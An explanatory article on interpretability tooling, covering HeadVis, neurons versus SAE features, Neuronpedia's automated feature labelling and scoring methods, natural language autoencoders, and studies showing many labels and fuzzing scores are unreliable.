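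*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) demonstrates HeadVis on an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Induction heads help a model repeat earlier text. If A was followed by B and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B, which makes B a likely next token. The example passage repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata" several times. When a visitor points at part of the name, orange lines lead back to the token that came after the same part in earlier copies. Grey lines show which later tokens attend to the one under the cursor.

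Qwen3.5-0.8B has 192 heads, so the site provides a Head Finder that ranks them by measures such as the induction score, the average weight a head gives to pairs of tokens that fit the A-B-A pattern. Other panels list the tokens that most often serve as a head's queries and keys. All of the site's HeadVis data comes from the Pile, so heads specialised for conversation may be hard to recognise.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the tool, describes several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that do more than earlier work had suggested. Researchers had studied one because it helps the model work out the width of a line of text. On general text, it also connects the pieces of long words and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. From the examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each year in turn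 into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples contained such a question. These questions are rare in general text, and the head seems to serve more broadly to repeat relevant information from earlier in the context.

A third head was even harder to understand from examples. Its strongest examples mentioned many places, and the researchers guessed from custom sentences that it picks out the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and a country, with one city outside that country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a",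 apparently because an earlier head had added information about Zambia at that position, which can't be seen from the words alone.

Luger and colleagues made these discoveries by typing in their own sentences, but the open-source version of HeadVis doesn't include the text box for doing this. Stored examples can help users form a hypothesis about a head, but they are often inadequate for testing it.

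### Features or neurons?

All of these pages are built on the assumption that the unit they describe is the right one. In its original case for SAE features, Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, though the obvious choice, were a bad one because so many of them are polysemantic. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0.

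Cammarata, who helped establish that view, now thinks the field misread its main examples. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the image model Inception V1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% were easy to interpret. The famous neuron for cats and cars may have responded to a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the essay.

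Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think them unrelated. If most neurons that seem to mix unrelated patterns develop this way, researchers can understand how the mixtures arose, and can study the model directly instead of training an SAE to approximate it.

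Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They examined three objections to neurons: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They accepted the third but found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

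Their "John" neuron, discussed earlier, contributes the word "John", but an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention that word. A dashboard that showed only top examples would therefore make some neurons look less coherent than they are.

Neurons have practical advantages for a host. They need no extra training, and because they are actual parts of the model, there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary size to choose. They also perform well in some uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

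In mixture-of-experts models, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or "experts". inneratom-ai found in two such models that neurons inside the experts looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and doesn't assume that the result will carry over.

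The choice of text is also a problem here. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A safety researcher would most need the neurons to remain readable in those situations. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

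Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, because most neurons could have readable pages even if the computation that connects them remained unexplained. The evidence from 2026 is a good reason to give neurons their own pages, which should include their outputs and both positive and negative activations. SAE features are still useful, because neurons exist only inside MLPs, while an SAE can also describe the residual stream, where the model combines the outputs of all its layers.

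Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on breaking models into parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards research with a nearer-term effect on safety, including studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

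## How are features labelled and searched?

Language models write nearly all of the labels on feature dashboards, because people can't read the passages for 50 million features. Researchers call this use of models automated interpretability, or auto-interp. One of Neuronpedia's two kinds of search matches queries against the labels, so they affect what visitors can find.

### How a language model writes a label

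Later labelling methods follow much the same steps as the one OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL in 2023. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

A program first chooses examples from a large sample of text, much as it does for a dashboard. OpenAI's program processed 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of university course notes. Paulo and colleagues processed 10 million tokens and took 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. The passages for one feature included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

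The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages where a feature was most active, the labels were short and specific but often didn't fit passages where it was weakly active. When they took equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range, some labels became too broad to be useful.

The program then marks the activations. OpenAI's prompt pairs every token with its activation. Paulo and colleagues keep each passage whole, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and list their activation strengths after the passage.

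Next, a language model reads the marked passages and concisely describes what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues told the model it could ignore uninformative examples. For the feature above, its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentioned returns and reversals. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200 with Llama 3.1 70B. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering took much longer and did not significantly improve the labels.

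Finally, the platform stores the answer. Neuronpedia records the method and the model next to each label, and a feature can have several. Neuronpedia has three for one feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT:

- "terms related to searching and seeking out information or objects", by GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's method;
- "'Search' or 'searching' preceding a preposition", by Gemini 2.0 Flash with a newer Neuronpedia method;
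- "search for", by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same newer method.

All three labels are about searching, but only the second and third include the detail that a preposition follows. Visitors who doubt a label can vote on it, write their own, or generate another with a method and model they choose.

### From "citation numbers" to "say 8"

Until June 2025, Neuronpedia's main labelling method was `oai_token-act-pair`, which uses OpenAI's prompts with newer models and longer passages. The labelling model receives only text and activations, so it can describe what activates a feature but has little information about the feature's effect on the output.

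Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a replacement called `np_max-act-logits`, which Neuronpedia modelled on the labelling in Anthropic's attribution-graph research. It gives the labelling model more to work with:

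- 24 tokens of text around each peak (the token where the feature is most active in a passage);
- a list of the peak tokens;
- a list of the tokens that come immediately after the peaks;
- the ten tokens with the highest logits.

The prompt contains instructions to find a pattern in these lists and to keep the answer brief, with examples of padding to avoid, such as "tokens related to the word". If the tokens after the peaks have a pattern, the model outputs "say" followed by that pattern.

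Lin published three comparisons, all for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B.

| Feature | Label from `oai_token-act-pair` | Label from `np_max-act-logits` | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5943, layer 21 | A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" | The top logits are all cities |
| 14110, layer 20 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" | "8" follows every peak |
| 11060, layer 21 | A 23-word description | "sounds" | The request for brevity |

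The second case is the most interesting because the top logits had nothing to do with the number 8, so they didn't help. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, had produced the label "citation numbers" with the old method.

"Say 8" is also a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The tokens after the peaks come from the stored texts, not from the model's output. They show that the feature is active just before an 8, as expected of a feature that predicts 8, but not that it makes an 8 more likely.

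Short labels can lose information too. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists a Llama 3.1 8B feature that Gemini 2.5 Flash described as "words that begin with the letter sequence 'Bro'". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* page shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same feature just "Bro" when using a simpler version of the new method that leaves out the logits. The example passage on that page is about someone named Brooks, but a reader who saw only the short label might think the feature was for slang.

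The choice of labelling model also affects the label. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page shows a feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B that the same method labelled "con" with Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" with GPT-4.1 nano. The example passage describes a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini's label apparently describes the token, while GPT-4.1 nano's describes the subject of the passage. Another label, by OpenAI's o3, starts with "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS", which looks like part of the model's working.

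Labelling models sometimes find no pattern. In May 2025 Neuronpedia tried OpenAI's prompt with the top logits added, and its *np_token-act-pair-logits* page includes the labels "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness". These are more useful than a confident guess because they show visitors the need to read the examples.

Lin acknowledged that `np_max-act-logits` may be worse at finding subtle patterns in longer texts, because it favours short answers and often works from lists of tokens without their full context, though he had not yet found a clear example. The 24-token window is also too short for features that depend on distant text. If a feature is active when a story contradicts something from several paragraphs earlier, the labelling model never receives the earlier part. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token passages, which have the same problem, and left such features for future work.

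Neuronpedia has since added `np_acts-logits-general`, which gives fewer instructions and relies more on the ability of the labelling model. It uses 24 tokens too.

### Scoring a label

A score measures how well another language model can predict a feature's activity from the label alone. The main methods are simulation, detection and fuzzing.

EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow.

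**Simulation** is OpenAI's original method. The scoring model reads the label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the actual activations $a_t$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Suppose the scoring model uses the broad label on an invented sentence, with each word treated as one token:

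| | I | won't | stop | until | the | next | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation for the broad label is 0.65, whereas an accurate label would score 1. The broad label would also score 1 if the sentence ended before "bus stop". EleutherAI warns that simulation favours broad labels for this reason. Researchers usually test a mix of top examples and random passages, and few random passages would contain "bus stop".

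**Detection** is an easier task. The scoring model reads whole passages and uses the label to decide which ones activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify the activating token.

**Fuzzing** tests a label on particular tokens. The program marks the active tokens in passages that activate the feature, and random tokens in other passages. The scoring model then decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label.

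The next table applies detection and fuzzing to four invented passages. Bold type shows the marks, which the scoring model receives only for fuzzing.

| Passage | Feature active? | Detection, broad label | Detection, narrow label | Fuzzing, broad label | Fuzzing, narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won't **stop** singing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| They don't **stop** for lunch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
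| We missed the **bus** stop | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The **soup** was cold | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The scores come from a formula on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of passages where the feature is active, and $TP$ is how many of them the scoring model identifies correctly. $N$ and $TN$ are the same counts for passages where the feature is inactive. Guessing at random would score about 0.5. To score a feature, Neuronpedia uses 100 active passages, ten from each of ten levels of activation, and 100 inactive ones.

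The broad label gets a perfect fuzzing score because it identifies the right token, even though it is wrong about the context. Detection reveals this mistake, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. In their comparison, fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of the labels.

Detection and fuzzing also cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features, using Llama 70B and 100 passages per feature, would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. That form needs the scoring model's probabilities for prompt tokens, which providers of the leading closed models don't offer. Without them, simulation would cost $18,700.

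According to the same paper's figures, even detection costs about 30 times as much as writing the label. That is probably one reason many labels have no score. Paulo and colleagues suggest a cheaper first check, at about $50 for 100,000 features. It uses the label as a search query and measures whether passages that activate the feature rank above those that don't.

None of these methods tests what a feature does to the output. OpenAI's "ablation scoring" replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A score of 1 meant the replacement made no difference, and 0 meant it was no better than using the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring took too much compute for routine use.

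Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring also changes the model, but it compares the resulting text with the label:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(w\mid i)-\log p(w\mid g)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the label, $g$ is text that the model writes normally, and $i$ is text that it writes while a program changes the feature. The probabilities $p$ come from the scoring model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts. The label "reputation" gets a high score if the scoring model rates it a much more likely description when given the altered text instead of the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test on average, so some of them may have clear effects that ordinary labels miss.

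A low score can therefore mean that the label is bad, that the feature has no simple meaning, or that the feature is best understood through its effects. Paulo and Belrose (2026) warn in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that label-based scores make it hard to separate the label's quality from the feature's interpretability.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a different way to turn a model's internal numbers, or activations, into words. An NLA is a pair of language models. The "activation verbalizer" writes a description of an activation, and the "activation reconstructor" tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

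Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to reduce the squared error between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(w)\|^2,\qquad w\sim V(h)$$

$V$ is the verbalizer, $w$ is the text it generates, and $R$ is the reconstructor. $V$ and $R$ both start as copies of the model under study, but $R$ keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. $R$ is trained by ordinary regression, and $V$ by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

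An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised many texts, and the verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text. After this stage, the NLAs typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Full training raised that to 60–80%.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then replaced "rabbit", usually with "mouse"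 or "house".

The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation. Their output often includes false statements about the text the model has just read, and training did not reduce the rate. General themes are more reliable than details. For example, the output for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

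Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers from the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, an AI safety research programme, started an NLA on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an NLA started on plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The researchers left open whether this would happen at larger scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average.

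#### Using an NLA on SAE features

Neuronpedia hosts Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Gemma-3-27B-IT and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes an experiment that gave the Gemma verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes matched the feature's top examples and its existing label. Lin and Chanin called the experiment "super unscientific" and said they had no idea why it sometimes worked.

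Surprisingly, the verbalizer can label a single feature's direction at all, even though it was trained on complete activations, which combine many features and are very different inputs. If this method became reliable, it would avoid the cost of a frontier model and the many arbitrary choices in writing an auto-interp prompt.

Lin and Chanin also built three ways to score ordinary labels with an NLA:

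| Method | What it compares | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `nla_reconstructor` | The feature's direction and the vector that the reconstructor makes from the label | Works poorly; scores were almost always very bad |
| `nla_verbalizer` | The meaning of the label and of the verbalizer's description | Works okay |
| `nla_verbalizer_last` | The same, using only the description's last paragraph | Slightly better |

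Lin and Chanin suspect that the first method is conceptually mistaken, probably because a feature's direction is too unlike a real activation. The third method works slightly better because these NLAs happen to write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself. It would fail with an NLA that wrote in another style, and Lin and Chanin call it "extremely hacky".

The two verbalizer methods measure whether two machine-written descriptions agree. Unlike detection and fuzzing, neither method checks the label against any text, so a high score could mean that both descriptions are wrong in the same way. Confabulation is also harder to spot here than in normal verbalizer use, because a feature's direction has no neighbouring tokens to compare.

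In June 2026 Lin and Chanin reported follow-up work by Francesco Zaffino, a contributor to the site. Zaffino altered the features' directions to look more like ordinary activations, which tended to make the descriptions depend less on quirks of the model. He also used one model's NLA to describe another model's features, after converting activations from one model to the other.

### Searching by meaning

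Users search for features by topic with "Search Explanations". It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In 2023, OpenAI used embeddings to cluster its neuron labels (Willison, 2023).

When a visitor searches for "cat", Neuronpedia uses an OpenAI model to convert the word into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. It then looks for feature labels with similar embeddings, so the results can include "feline", "tabby" and "animal". These details come from Neuronpedia's setup guide, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On a private copy of the site, this search returns nothing without an OpenAI key.

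This search can't find a feature that has no label, and it finds a badly labelled one only for queries that match the bad label. Before Lin relabelled feature 14110, for instance, someone interested in how Gemma predicts the number 8 would have had to search for citations to find it. Gemma-2-2B's "con" feature might appear in searches about science because of GPT-4.1 nano's label.

### Searching by inference

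"Search via Inference", the tool behind the *Great Expectations* example, runs a visitor's text through the model and ranks the active features. By default, it ranks them by their strongest activation on any token. If the visitor selects certain tokens, it ranks them by their total activation on those tokens instead. Visitors can also limit the results to certain layers.

A more detailed version shows the most active features for every token. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on a text about the Magna Carta, where the top feature was labelled "historical references" and was active on 14 tokens. This version covers only one SAE at a time.

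Some features are active on so many texts that they crowd out more informative ones, so a slider hides features above a chosen density. Another setting hides the marker at the start of a text, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others.

The slider can also hide useful features. Lin wanted a feature for words that start with "z", so he entered several such words and raised the density limit, because a general feature like this should be active more often than one for "zebra". He found a candidate and used the API to test it on all 427 words in a list of English Scrabble words beginning with "z". Every word activated it, but he would also have to test other words to show that it responds only to z-words.

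Labels don't affect the ranking. The activations come from the model and the SAE, and Neuronpedia adds the labels when it displays the results. A mislabelled or unlabelled feature therefore appears in the same place as it would with an accurate label. A wrong label may still mislead a visitor reading the list, but the visitor can check it against the examples on the feature's dashboard.

To use inference search, the visitor has to think of a text that activates the feature, and Neuronpedia has to keep the model running. On the page for Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, visitors can search the labels, but inference search is switched off and they have to ask the Neuronpedia team to enable it.

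## How accurate are the labels and their scores?

Many labels on hosted platforms are wrong, and some features have no single meaning for a label to describe. In the best hand check so far, only 23 of 200 randomly chosen features on Neuronpedia had both a recognisable pattern and a label that described it. Automatic scores are an unreliable guide to which labels are accurate, because a test's design can make high scores easy to get.

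### A hand check of 200 features

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, checked Neuronpedia's labels because they wanted to train a language model on them. Their model receives a feature's direction, without example texts, and writes a label. It needs thousands of well-labeled features to learn how to do this. Bad labels would have taught it wrong answers and made the final test unreliable, because that test measured how often its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's.

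Researchers checked the labels of 200 features from an SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. The SAE has about 262,000 features and covers the residual stream after layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, they read the top-activating examples, decided whether these had a pattern in common, and compared any pattern with the label.

| Finding | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 155 | 77.5% |
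| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

Relabelling could fix the 22 inaccurate labels, because those features have a pattern that the labelling model missed. It would do little for the 155 features without a pattern, where a stronger labelling model might only write a more convincing guess.

Some of the 155 may still have a meaning that the examples don't reveal, because it lies in their effect on the output or depends on text outside the stored passage.

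Labels can also be partly right. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but in each example the feature activates most strongly on the word "forever". Another feature, labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", activates most strongly on the word "lively", even in passages about debates. These labels give the general subject, but someone relying on them might expect the features to respond to many other words.

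### How far the result generalises

The sample is small, so the share of features in this SAE without a coherent pattern is probably between 72% and 83%. About half of the remaining labels were judged accurate, but this estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 45 features. Its plausible range is roughly 37% to 66%. Meng and colleagues also don't report how many people judged the features or how often the judges agreed.

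The labels for layer 31 may be worse than most. Meng and colleagues later filtered the labels of several SAEs and trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 from each, depending on how many passed. They used 48,000 from layer 16 of the same model and 24,000 each from layers 40 and 53, but only 12,000 from layer 31. In both of the smaller Gemma 3 models they used, the fewest labels also came from a middle layer. This comparison is rough, because the number of features with labels may vary between SAEs, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 77.5% figure to all of Neuronpedia.

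Features with low index numbers passed the filter more often. Gemma Scope 2 uses "Matryoshka" training, which requires the first features in the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. A visitor who browses upwards from feature 0 will therefore probably overestimate the SAE's overall quality.

### Filtering the labels

Meng and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the labels in two stages. For each feature, the program collected up to 12 different examples, with up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. It marked the peak token and any others with at least 60% of the peak's activation. Qwen then judged three things:

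- how consistent the marked tokens were, from 1 to 5;
- how specific the label was, from 1 to 5;
- whether the label fitted the marked token in each example.

To pass the first stage, a feature needed at least 3 for both ratings and a label that fitted at least 75% of the examples. The second stage used up to eight examples and required ratings of at least 4 and a label that fitted at least 87.5% of them, or seven out of eight. Qwen's instructions were not to accept a label just because it matched the topic of the sentence, and to give low ratings to vague labels such as "sentence endings".

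Meng and colleagues read 50 of the pairs that passed the filter and found them generally sound. But the filter uses only a feature's strongest examples, so a label that is wrong about weaker activations can still pass.

### Writing text from the label

A label can also be tested by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the feature activates. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had GPT-5.4 mini write ten sentences from each label. A sentence succeeded if the feature's activation on any token was more than half of the highest value that Neuronpedia had stored for it. For feature $i$, the score is

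$$G_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_t z_i(x_k,t)>\frac{M_i}{2}\right]$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$th sentence, $z_i(x_k,t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$, and $M_i$ is the stored maximum. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the average success rate for 300 features in each of six layers. GPT-4o mini wrote the default labels. The last column is for SAEExplainer, a model that He and colleagues trained to write labels.

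| Model and layer | Default label | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

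In one failure, a feature in Gemma-2-9B had a default label about web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about HTML did not activate it. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart produced an activation of 135.5, above the stored maximum of 80.6.

Stronger models make similar mistakes. GPT-5 labelled a Llama feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with several such verbs did not activate it. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of that kind activated it.

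Some of the labels that failed may still be correct, because half of the maximum is a demanding threshold and a sentence can fit a broad label without containing the particular word that activates the feature. He and colleagues therefore ran an easier test, with five sentences that fitted the label and five on unrelated subjects. A label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. Default labels passed for between 38% and 70% of features, depending on the layer. Failing this test is stronger evidence that a label is wrong, because sentences written to fit the label activated the feature no more than unrelated ones did.

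The default labels also helped people only slightly. Three annotators each read 50 labels, with two similar texts for each, and chose the text they thought activated the feature. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers. The annotators averaged 31 with default labels, 37.3 with GPT labels, 40.7 with Claude labels and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's.

Vague labels are a particular problem for search. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions. Of these pairs, 15.9% were also among the 10% with the most similar default labels, compared with the 10% expected if labels were unrelated to directions. In one pair, the default labels for a feature for HTML and CSS and a feature for database code both began "Technical terms related to".

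### Features that miss relevant text

Sometimes a label fairly describes a feature's examples, but the feature doesn't activate on other texts of the same kind. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. If a feature's examples were all about watermelons but it activated on only three of ten new sentences about watermelons, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.3.

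Tian and colleagues measured this without labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it, however weakly. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

They began with 10,000 features from a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B and excluded those that were too rare or that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of those were also sensitive, but 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

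GPT-4.1 mini could have caused these failures by writing poor imitations, so human annotators rated 62 of the failed imitations alongside real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the imitations indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there, so a visitor who relied on the mathematics feature to find all mathematical text would miss that passage. Training encourages absorption by penalizing active features.

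Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. These averages apply only to fairly common features that work on short passages.

The test by He and colleagues can't distinguish low sensitivity from a bad label, so its success rates understate the accuracy of some labels. But low sensitivity alone probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because better labels for the same features raised the success rate in nearly every comparison.

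### A high score without reading the label

The scores have a separate problem. In fuzzing, a language model decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit a label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features in GPT-2 Small. The language models, almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838.

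Chen compared them with a simple rule: answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. This rule uses neither the label nor the words in the passage, and it scored 0.979.

The rule works because the program treats active and inactive passages differently. Each of these runs used 20 active passages and five inactive ones, far fewer than the 100 of each in Neuronpedia's description of its method. The program prepared them as follows:

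1. It cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the peak, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them.
2. It marked every token with at least 30% of the peak's activation, which nearly always included the ninth.
3. Inactive passages have no peak, so it marked randomly chosen positions. It restarted the random-number generator from the same seed each time, which gave a feature's inactive passages the same marked positions, almost never including the ninth.

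The program also marked more tokens in inactive passages (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

The middle-token result is less certain because Neuronpedia stores the passages, the activations and the models' answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's public code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If that inference is wrong, the marks in inactive passages may have been elsewhere. If their positions were random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 on average and would beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The result for the number of marks is more secure because it doesn't depend on their positions.

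Longer passages don't solve the problem. Chen also found 27 newer runs for 12 features in Gemma-2-2B, in which passages had 127 tokens and the peak could be anywhere. The middle-token rule scored 0.552, little better than guessing. But a rule that counts marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring program has a similar flaw. It always marks one particular position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978.

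### What the shortcut does not show

Chen's result doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. The models usually gave the right answer in passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong one, but there were only 16 such passages for each model tested. The models also tended to do better on features for which counting marks worked well. Chen leaves open whether the number of marks influenced them or whether those features were easier.

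Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features score best. Chen used a commercial model called Jev to predict the activations of 49 features on both Neuronpedia's stored passages and longer passages cut at random positions. Jev's average correlation with the real activations fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the longer ones, but the features ranked fairly similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is somewhat reassuring, though one scoring model and 49 features from one SAE are too few to rule out a problem.

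According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text collection and of examples affects scores more than architecture does, and changes which features rank highest. Small differences between labels' scores are unreliable. When Chen split a set of test passages in half, a different label for a feature scored best on each half 25–31% of the time.

A score of 0.84 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The label may be good, but a scorer that never read it could have done as well on the same passages.

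### Scores that favour labels of the wrong breadth

As the earlier "stop" example showed, a label that is too broad can score well on a test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares three measures on an invented neuron that responds to pets. The example uses six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so a test that uses only those pictures gives it a perfect score. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, though it fits none of the pictures that leave the neuron inactive.

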